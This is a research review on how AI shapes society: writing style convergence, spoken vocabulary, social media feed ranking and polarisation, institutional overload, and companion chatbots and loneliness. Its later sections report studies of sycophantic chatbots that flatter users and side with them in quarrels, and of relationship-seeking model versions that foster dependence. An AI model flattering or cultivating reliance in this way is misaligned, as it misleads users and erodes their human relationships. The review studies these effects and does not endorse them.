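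The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the sort of people who leave ratings had changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its models on such ratings could unintentionally encourage the pattern.

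### Writing becomes more uniform

Most of the evidence on convergence comes from language. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed over 880,000 texts. In their cleanest test, they had three LLMs polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and compared how much the texts' complexity scores varied before and after polishing.

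The content stayed almost the same, but the style became more uniform. Sourati and colleagues put the reduction in variance at 21–50%, which means the typical distance between texts shrank by about 11–29%. The effect depended on the model and the instruction. When Meta's Llama 3 rephrased the stories, variance halved. When it only corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts, variance rose by about a quarter, though this increase wasn't quite significant by the main test. LLM editing made writing more uniform in ten of the twelve combinations the researchers highlight.

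This test shows what happens if everybody gives their text to an LLM and accepts the result. Real writers reject suggestions, edit the output or never use an LLM, so the researchers also tracked Reddit stories, local American news articles and paper abstracts from 2018 onwards. Variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release.

The trends are weaker evidence than the rewriting test. In the abstracts, variance had already been falling for years, and it then fell nearly three times as fast. In the local news, variance dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released. Few contributors can have been using ChatGPT at that point, so something else probably played a part. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that looked AI-written in earlier months helped predict variance in later months. It did for the stories and the abstracts but not for the news. For the stories, the test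 used the 20 preceding months to explain each month in a series of only 83, so the result could partly reflect noise.

### What happened to "delve"?

Writers can copy a word from a chatbot without adopting it into their own vocabulary. This is much less likely in unscripted speech, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to screen out monologues and scripted exchanges. The revised version of their paper, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, covers podcasts up to April 2026.

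Researchers identified words that ChatGPT favours by having OpenAI's models edit human texts and comparing the vocabulary before and after. The clearest case was "delve". In a set of scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word were about 380 times higher after GPT-3.5 had edited them.

Vocabulary changes for many reasons, so counting such words before and after ChatGPT's release isn't enough to measure its effect. In the same podcasts, "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021, and "gpu" became more common as the field of machine learning grew. Yakura and colleagues therefore estimated how often people would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. They used the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison case by mixing several real ones. Economists and political scientists often use it to study how a policy affects a single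 country or region.

Here the comparison cases, or "donors", are other words. If yⱼ(t) is the share of episodes in month t that contain donor word j, the synthetic version of "delve" is

ŷ(t) = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + wₙyₙ(t)

The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The researcher chooses the weights that make the mixture match "delve" as closely as possible before the release, then keeps them fixed. The estimated effect is the gap between "delve" and the mixture after the release.

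Suppose, for example, that before the release one donor word appears in 8 episodes per thousand and another in 12, while "delve" appears in 10. An equal mixture of the two matches "delve". If the donors later rise to 9 and 13, the mixture predicts 11 for "delve". If people actually say it in 14 episodes per thousand, ChatGPT's estimated effect is an extra 3. (In reality, the match has to hold month after month, not just once. Yakura and colleagues used six years of data and up to 100 donors.)

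The method rests on three assumptions. First, nobody changed their speech in anticipation of ChatGPT, which seems safe. Second, the mixture has followed the real word closely for long enough that the match isn't a coincidence. Third, ChatGPT hasn't affected the donor words. This is the weakest of the three, since ChatGPT might alter the use of almost any word. To make it more plausible, Yakura and colleagues chose donors that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and left out the words closest in meaning to "delve". If people say "delve" instead of "explore", they use "explore" less, which would make it a misleading comparison.

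In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than its synthetic version between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. To check whether this was chance, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donor words, as though ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. None departed as far from its synthetic version as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. They also tested 28 earlier dates as if each were the release date, and the words that ChatGPT favours most showed no comparable acceleration at any of them.

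Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic versions, 13 of them clearly. "Delve" rose by about 30% in business and education podcasts but by only 9% in a general sample, and it fell slightly in sports podcasts. Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become rarer.

Then, in mid-2024, use of "delve" began to fall. By the end of the data, people said it 15% less than the synthetic version predicts on science and technology podcasts, and 35% less in the general sample. OpenAI's newer models used the word less, and people had begun to mock it as a sign of AI writing. Encountering the word less often might explain a return to its old level, but the drop below that level suggests that speakers were deliberately avoiding it. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed popular, perhaps because nobody made fun of them.

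### Can a short chat change someone's vocabulary?

The podcasts don't show who had used ChatGPT, so a speaker might have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, an article or another guest. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a game where they had to pick out one of six pictures from a chatbot's description. The players didn't know that the chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup", which the researchers had chosen at random for each player.

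After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of them said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the chatbot's wording merely reflected a trend people had started. But people also pick up words from human partners to a similar degree. The experiment also took only one session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

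The results also weaken one remedy for feedback loops, which is to keep adding text from people the model hasn't influenced. If ChatGPT's vocabulary has entered spontaneous speech, even transcripts of unaided conversation may show the model's influence.

### Do similar words mean similar thoughts?

People can change their wording, for example by saying "mug" instead of "cup", without changing their minds about anything. Some of the strongest evidence against inferring values from style comes from Sourati and colleagues' own data. They trained software to guess writers' traits from their texts, including age group, political party and moral concerns, and then applied it to versions of the same texts that LLMs had rewritten. The software was less accurate on the rewritten texts, and its errors tended to make the writers seem older, male, Democratic, less empathetic and more concerned about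 morality than they were.

The writers' values had not changed. A historian who tracked a society's morals through its emails and essays might therefore conclude that people became more moralistic and less empathetic after 2022, even if they had only started using writing assistants. Readers could make the same mistake about one another. If everyone's letters sound a little sterner than the people who wrote them, people may come to expect sternness, and the norm could change even if nobody's values did.

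There is some evidence that writing with AI can affect what people think. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which people wrote about a public issue with an assistant that favoured one side, and afterwards reported opinions closer to that side. Most didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't prevent it. But those assistants supplied arguments as well as phrases, so an assistant that only corrects grammar might have no such effect.

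AI can also make ideas more alike. Rahman and colleagues mention research in which stories that people wrote with ideas from AI resembled one another more than stories written without them. This is closer to convergence in thought than shared word choice is, because a plot is part of what a story says. Still, two people who use the same plot may have quite different views of the world. Sourati and colleagues argue in a review that LLMs threaten diversity in perspectives and reasoning as well as in language, but they acknowledge that researchers still have much to learn about the effect on thought.

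In the experiments so far, wording and values have changed separately. In Rahman and colleagues' study, value priorities shifted in one direction while the advice stayed as varied as before. In the rewriting test, styles converged while the texts' meaning and their writers' values stayed the same. Researchers who want to know whether a population's values are converging will have to ask the same people about their values directly, more than once.

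They will also need a good comparison group. People who choose to use chatbots heavily may already have been more ambitious or more conventional, and a nationwide change could reflect a recession or an election. A synthetic control can help when an event affects some words or places but not others, but there is no list of values that ChatGPT definitely hasn't affected. For values, a more convincing study would randomly give some people access to an assistant and follow everyone for months. Rahman and colleagues also call for studies of repeated use, because their single session can't show whether the shifts would accumulate or would weaken as people got used to the chatbot.

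## What happens to public attention when AI selects, writes and summarises?

Some of the best evidence on how AI affects people over weeks or months comes from social media feeds, because researchers can randomly assign users to different ways of ranking posts. A feed can influence values and norms indirectly, by changing which events, opinions and people its users notice.

### How a feed ranker orders posts

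A feed ranker collects posts that a user could see, predicts how the user would react to each one, combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of reaction, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included reposting a tweet, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. A common way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum:

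score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted reaction, and each w is the weight that the company gives it.

Suppose the ranker in the invented town has three posts to show a resident. The numbers here are made up. The first weighting puts a weight of 1 on the chance of a click and 1 on each minute of expected viewing time. The second keeps both and adds a weight of 3 on the chance that the resident, if asked, would want more posts like this one.

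| Post | Chance of a click | Viewing time (minutes) | Chance of wanting more | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| An insulting attack on a political party | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| A guide to the new bus timetable | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The attack ranks first under the first weighting and last under the second, although the resident and the predictions are the same. It stays first until the weight on wanting more passes 1.8. In practice, companies constantly observe clicks and viewing time but rarely learn what users would say they want, so they have much less data for the third prediction.

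Angry posts may get attention because people stop to read insults they wish they hadn't seen, or because users deliberately follow angry accounts. To separate these explanations, Milli and colleagues collected the top ten tweets Twitter's ranker chose for each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

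The tweets the ranker chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the ranker's tweets very slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than the latest political tweets (−0.18). Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the ranker on, so time spent is a poor guide to whether people are getting the political posts they want.

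### Do feeds change political opinions?

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Other researchers have changed people's feeds and then surveyed their opinions. Many of them study affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party's supporters rather than disagreement with its policies. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

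Early results suggested that changing people's feeds had little effect on their political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that reduced reposts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements also found no detectable change in attitudes.

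*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*, reports an experiment that directly targeted hostile posts. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 X users and installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. An LLM checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

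After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States. But the margins of error are wide, and the warming could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Users also felt less angry and sad while reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Reposts, likes and time on the site didn't change detectably.

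Gauthier and colleagues studied X's own ranking algorithm in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters had already been using the ranked feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching it both on and off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. A combined index of opinions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither party allegiance nor affective polarisation changed detectably.

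Switching the ranker off didn't reverse these changes. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this, because about three times as many participants had started with the ranked feed as with the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranker showed people conservative activists, some people followed them, and those accounts remained in their feeds after they switched the ranker off. People who had switched the ranker on did follow more such accounts. However, users who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

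### Why the experiments disagree

The Meta result is less surprising if following new accounts makes a ranker's influence last. The 2020 experiment removed a ranker after it had already helped users decide whom to follow, so it couldn't show what happens when someone first encounters one.

A chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts flagged as hostile further down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. That targeting may explain why they changed people's feelings towards the other party in one week, when Gauthier and colleagues didn't in seven. Opinions about recent news also seem easier to change than party loyalties, so an experiment that measures only loyalties can miss an effect.

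The effect of ranking also depends on the platform. In 2023, X's ranker showed Democrats, Republicans and independents more conservative posts than the chronological feed did. A ranker that showed each side more of its own posts might push people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

None of these surveys measured values in Schwartz's sense. An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, came closer to measuring norms. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* describes how researchers randomly gave 2,000 users one of three feeds. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* reports that a feed ranked by engagement increased moral outrage and political content, compared with a chronological feed, by roughly 37% before the 2024 US election and nearly 80% after it. The engagement-ranked feed also made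 users worse at judging social norms. People who overestimate how common outrage is may come to accept it or join in, which could make it as common as they thought.

### When AI also writes and summarises

So far, the ranker has chosen from posts that exist anyway. LLMs make it easier to produce more posts, which changes what the ranker selects even if nobody alters its weights. Suppose the town's residents write 1,000 posts a day and the feed has room for 50. LLMs then add 9,000 more a day, with scores that follow the same bell curve as the human ones. The feed now shows the top 0.5% of posts instead of the top 5%, and about 45 of the 50 come from LLMs. The average score of a displayed post rises from 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations above the mean.

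Readers gain from this if the score tracks what they want. If it tracks only what holds their attention, the feed becomes more gripping without becoming more useful, even though the LLMs' posts are no more gripping on average than people's.

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) argues that checking content remains slow while producing it becomes nearly free. In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire, and tracing them took a multi-state investigation. Even a fake that fools hardly anyone takes up the time of those who refute it. In 2022, for example, the Ukrainian government had to respond quickly to a crude video in which Zelensky appeared to surrender. Platforms that receive more material than people can review also rely more on easily manipulated automated signals,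 such as how fast a post spreads or how many accounts repeat it.

Assistants that summarise articles save readers time but can also reduce the income that pays for the articles. Suppose a town's newspaper spends £300 on a report about a council meeting and earns 5p per visit. It needs 6,000 visits to break even and usually gets 10,000. If half the readers read only an assistant's summary, the paper gets 5,000 visits and loses £50. It may then stop covering the council, leaving the assistant with nothing to summarise. The town would then give its council less attention, even though every reader had received a quick and correct answer.

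The newspaper could instead charge readers, sell its archive to AI companies, publish cheaper articles written by an LLM, or choose topics that the feed ranker ranks highly. Publishing LLM articles would add to the number of posts, and choosing topics to suit the ranker would increase its influence over what journalists cover. Publishers already have reason to worry about rankers, because Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations wrote 27% of the posts in X users' chronological feeds but only 11% in their ranked feeds.

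To measure how many visits publishers lose because of summaries, researchers would need to randomly show or hide summaries for the same searches. Comparing searches with and without summaries could give the wrong estimate, because a search for a date may produce a summary more often than a search for an investigative report, and would lead to fewer visits even without one.

Summaries may also change how people look for information. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which people who searched for political topics with an LLM sought confirmation of their views more than people who used conventional search, even when the underlying sources were balanced. They add that competitors can publicly challenge a newspaper's mistake, whereas a chatbot gives its answer in private. If the residents of a town all read slightly different summaries, they may find it harder to notice an error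 they share.

### Institutions have limited attention too

Public bodies depend on people not contacting them too often. Writing a comment on a proposed regulation takes effort, which keeps the number of comments low enough for officials to read. Even without AI, activists can send more than officials can easily handle. After the 2020 election, they sent Maricopa County in Arizona so many requests for public records that it had to divert substantial staff time from running elections.

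Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI makes such overload much easier to cause. In their main example, a citizen uses AI to generate thousands of "quasi-legitimate" comments to an agency. No comment is toxic or breaks an AI company's rules, but together there are more than the agency can process. The same could happen if thousands of people each sent one sincere comment that an assistant had helped them write. This would be harder to handle, because the agency couldn't discard the comments without ignoring real citizens.

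They compare the situation to a congestion game, in which each person's sensible choice slows a shared resource for everyone. Suppose an agency can read 20,000 comments, and 20,000 people send one each. The agency reads them all. If everyone instead sends ten different versions to be safe, the agency receives 200,000 comments and reads a random tenth. On average, each person still gets one comment read, but about 35% of people have none read (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Yet anyone who went back to sending one comment would have a 90% chance of being ignored.

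The agency could use AI to sort the comments, but sorting errors would then determine whom officials hear. Software that detects AI-written text is unreliable, especially after light editing, so a filter strict enough to block the mass of AI-written comments would also reject comments from real citizens. Fees or complicated forms would reduce the number of comments but favour people with money and time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would prefer agencies to verify that a real person stands behind each submission, without invading anyone's privacy, and to test public channels under heavy load before they fail.

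Their position paper doesn't measure how often agencies are overwhelmed. It may also understate the benefits, since an assistant can help someone who writes poorly make a good point that officials would otherwise never have heard. An agency can group comments that make the same argument, which would greatly reduce the work if most of the extra comments repeat one another. But norms could change on both sides. If officials come to assume that a letter took no effort, they may stop treating it as a sign that somebody cares, and citizens may stop expecting a reply.

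### Ranking by what people say they want

A ranker could give more weight to users' stated preferences, as the second weighting does in the example above. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each user's roughly 20 tweets according to whether the user wanted to see more like them. These feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

However, the feeds were less partisan almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may sincerely prefer a feed where the only insults are aimed at their opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feeds became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side. A real platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets,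 so it might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

### Ranking for agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one post, while 45% of each party like another. If the parties are the same size, the first post gets more likes overall. A bridging ranker could score each post by its approval in the party that likes it less, which would rank the second post higher, with 45% against 10%.

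Jason Burton and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment that the University of Copenhagen describes in *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. After 500 Americans rated 72 short posts, another 1,000 gave their views on the same topics, read feeds of three posts and gave their views again. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Another ranker favoured posts likely to improve the accuracy of the group's judgements, and it improved factual accuracy. Feeds of posts popular with each person's own political side led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, but participants rated those feeds as more "insightful". The experiment measured effects immediately after people read three posts, so it provides little evidence about daily use.

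The longest of these field tests is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. Participants received their normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

- Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage.
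- One replaced political posts with others that an LLM expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- One showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation. The change is still very small for an individual. Moving 0.027 standard deviations from the middle takes someone past only about 1% of the population.

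Adding news and promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones were the only two alternatives that had statistically significant effects on polarisation by themselves. Promoting constructive posts alone did not, although the experiment couldn't establish that it worked less well than doing both. Trust in other people rose slightly, but there was no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes.

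People with the less divisive feeds spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A company that makes its feed less divisive may therefore lose little to its competitors, and could even gain.

The Bluesky researchers tried a simpler ranker, which reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies, without judging the content of posts. Northwestern University (2026) reports that users saw less contentious content and still had a positive experience. With this approach, a company doesn't have to decide which opinions are constructive. Bridging is more open to the objection that it gives a company that role. An accurate post about an injustice that the majority prefers to ignore might score badly because it divides people. Stray and colleagues say that they want to make conflict more constructive rather than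 eliminate it, but a numerical score based on approval from both sides doesn't distinguish a fair compromise from a bland evasion.

The effects could be larger or smaller if a platform changed everyone's feed. Most users in the experiments kept posting as before, but Stray and colleagues expect that politicians, journalists and other prominent users would write more constructively if the ranker rewarded it. A platform could also change feeds in its mobile app, where people do most of their scrolling and where the researchers' extension couldn't change them. But people could use LLMs to mass-produce posts that score well on bridging, so the platform would have to keep checking whether both sides still valued the high-scoring posts.

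## How does talking to AI change what people expect of one another?

Conversations with AI can affect relationships between people in three ways. They can replace human contact, for instance if a resident of the invented town spends her evenings with the companion app instead of phoning her sister. They can add to it, if the app encourages her to call or keeps her company when nobody would have called her. They can also change how she judges human company. The app answers at once, never seems bored and seldom disagrees, so after a year she may talk to her sister as often as before but find the conversations more tiring.

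Changed standards could spread to people who don't use AI. The sister may start replying faster and arguing less to keep the peace, and her friends may then come to expect the same of her and of each other. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, compares this to email, which changed how soon people expected colleagues to respond. A few users could be enough to start this. If one resident in ten used the app, and people made friends regardless of who used it, about 65% of residents with ten friends would have at least one friend who used it. But one friend's expectations may not change anyone's behaviour.

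### How many people confide in chatbots?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a census-representative survey of 2,028 British adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were far more common for this than dedicated companion apps (68% against 5%). The survey gives no figures for separate age groups, but each extra year of age was associated with about 2% lower odds of such use. By that estimate, the odds for a 60-year-old are a little under half those for a 20-year-old.

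American figures on personal use of AI vary a great deal with the question asked. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 12% of teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites others in which nearly a third of teenagers have "serious conversations" with AI instead of people, and nearly half of adults under 30 have asked it for relationship advice. Asking once how to word a text message is a much smaller step than relying on a chatbot for support. In a September 2026 survey by Elon University, 27% of American adults who use the internet reported significant emotional or social interactions with LLMs, according to the Greek site Jenny.gr's *Οι άνθρωποι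 που χρησιμοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για συντροφιά* (2026).

### Do chatbots relieve loneliness?

AI companions often reduce loneliness for a short time. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. The control group's loneliness also fell, perhaps because the daily check-ins made them feel that somebody cared. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger.

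Longer trials are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 new university students who spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, though the comparison slightly favoured the human partners because the students had met them briefly beforehand. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks with a companion chatbot had no more effect on loneliness than playing word games. The chatbot's users did express a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which is weak evidence that AI adds to human contact, but their social lives hadn't detectably changed.

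PsyPost reports a study with more positive results, in which people who used the companion app Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious after one, three and five months than a group with access to counselling and mental health events.

Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the largest of these trials. They used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. With it they made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. Each of the 2,028 adults in the trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

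At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI company in future, each by about 6 points. Their emotional and social health was no better. Participants who had discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

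About 23% of participants became more reluctant to part with the AI while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show it. But the study covered only four weeks of short, paid conversations, so it can't show how many people with this pattern would develop a serious problem.

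### Do chatbots replace human contact?

To look for signs that chatbots replace human contact, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

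Participants who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for where they started on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone going through a bad month may talk to a chatbot more and see friends less. The psychologist Dunigan Folk told 404 Media that in his own study, which followed people over time, chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation and isolation predicted later chatbot use. Both effects were small. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less interaction with people.

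A trial from the summer of 2026 avoids part of this problem by taking AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, as a control, one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for lapses.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move someone of median loneliness past about 4% of the population. That group also met more people in person, and its members were still less lonely two weeks after the trial. Mood and general well-being didn't detectably change.

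Few of these participants had used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. So the writing assistant in the invented town, like the companion app, could also reduce human contact, because residents no longer need to ask each other for help.

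The trial has some weaknesses. In the control group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and the people who left may have differed from those who stayed. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which could have influenced their answers. They had all agreed to give it up for $40 a week, so the trial left out anyone who valued it more than that. Some participants credited their better social lives to spending less time on their devices, and a ban on video games might have reduced that time too.

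### Flattery and unrepaired quarrels

In AI research, "sycophancy" means excessively agreeing with or flattering the user. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

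Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read one reply, which approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows the effects of flattery relative to criticism.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
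|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In these letters, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing such a letter for a researcher is easier than sending it, but it is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating is.

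These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so criticism may account for as much of the difference as flattery does. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues later compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the flattered participants didn't blame the other person more or find it harder to see that person's point of view. People may still be less willing to apologise after flattery, but this result makes it harder to attribute the difference in the earlier experiments to flattery alone.

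A human adviser might not have done better, because people are also likely to flatter, as Meng points out in *Science* (quoted in the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026). Cheng and colleagues replied that users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral judge and an assistant, so no single human comparison is quite right. People can at least tell that a friend who always takes their side is a friend, whereas participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

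### Do people judge human company differently?

Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that talking to AI changes people's standards for one another. Over three weeks, 1,364 participants either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none, as a control group. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one.

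The flattering chatbot's users spent about as much time with other people, and felt about as well understood by them, as the neutral chatbot's users did. They were less satisfied with similar company, which is roughly what we would expect if their standards had risen. The flattering chatbot had also made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. Participants for whom this gap was smaller tended to be less satisfied with human company.

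However, the effect is small, and nobody measured the standards themselves. Satisfaction was one of the trial's exploratory outcomes, and the researchers had chosen dilemmas where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In a shorter experiment, people who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem would take more effort. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough, which suggests that chatbots can replace conversations with people and change people's standards at the same time.

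Interviews show how AI can change what people expect of romantic partners, but not how common these changes are. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) describes Chinese women whose AI boyfriends on the app Soul were so attentive that the women came to expect more of men offline. The AI boyfriends also sometimes forgot who the women were, which led some users to expect less of the AI instead. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), users compared their partners with an AI that offered approval without conflict, and found ordinary disagreements harder to bear. Some young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) came to want partners who were obedient or had high social status, while others raised their standards for their own behaviour.

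### Who gains and who loses?

The case for AI company is strongest for people who would otherwise have none. A trial that compares a chatbot with a friendly peer among students is weak evidence about a housebound widower with nobody to text. Durham University Business School's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* suggests that companions may help most during temporary loneliness, such as after a move to a new place. Some users also treat the conversations as practice. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites interviews in which Replika users said their companions had encouraged them to be more open with people, and other research in which users became more comfortable in company. These are users' own accounts, and a trial would be needed to show whether people who rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot then handle the real one better.

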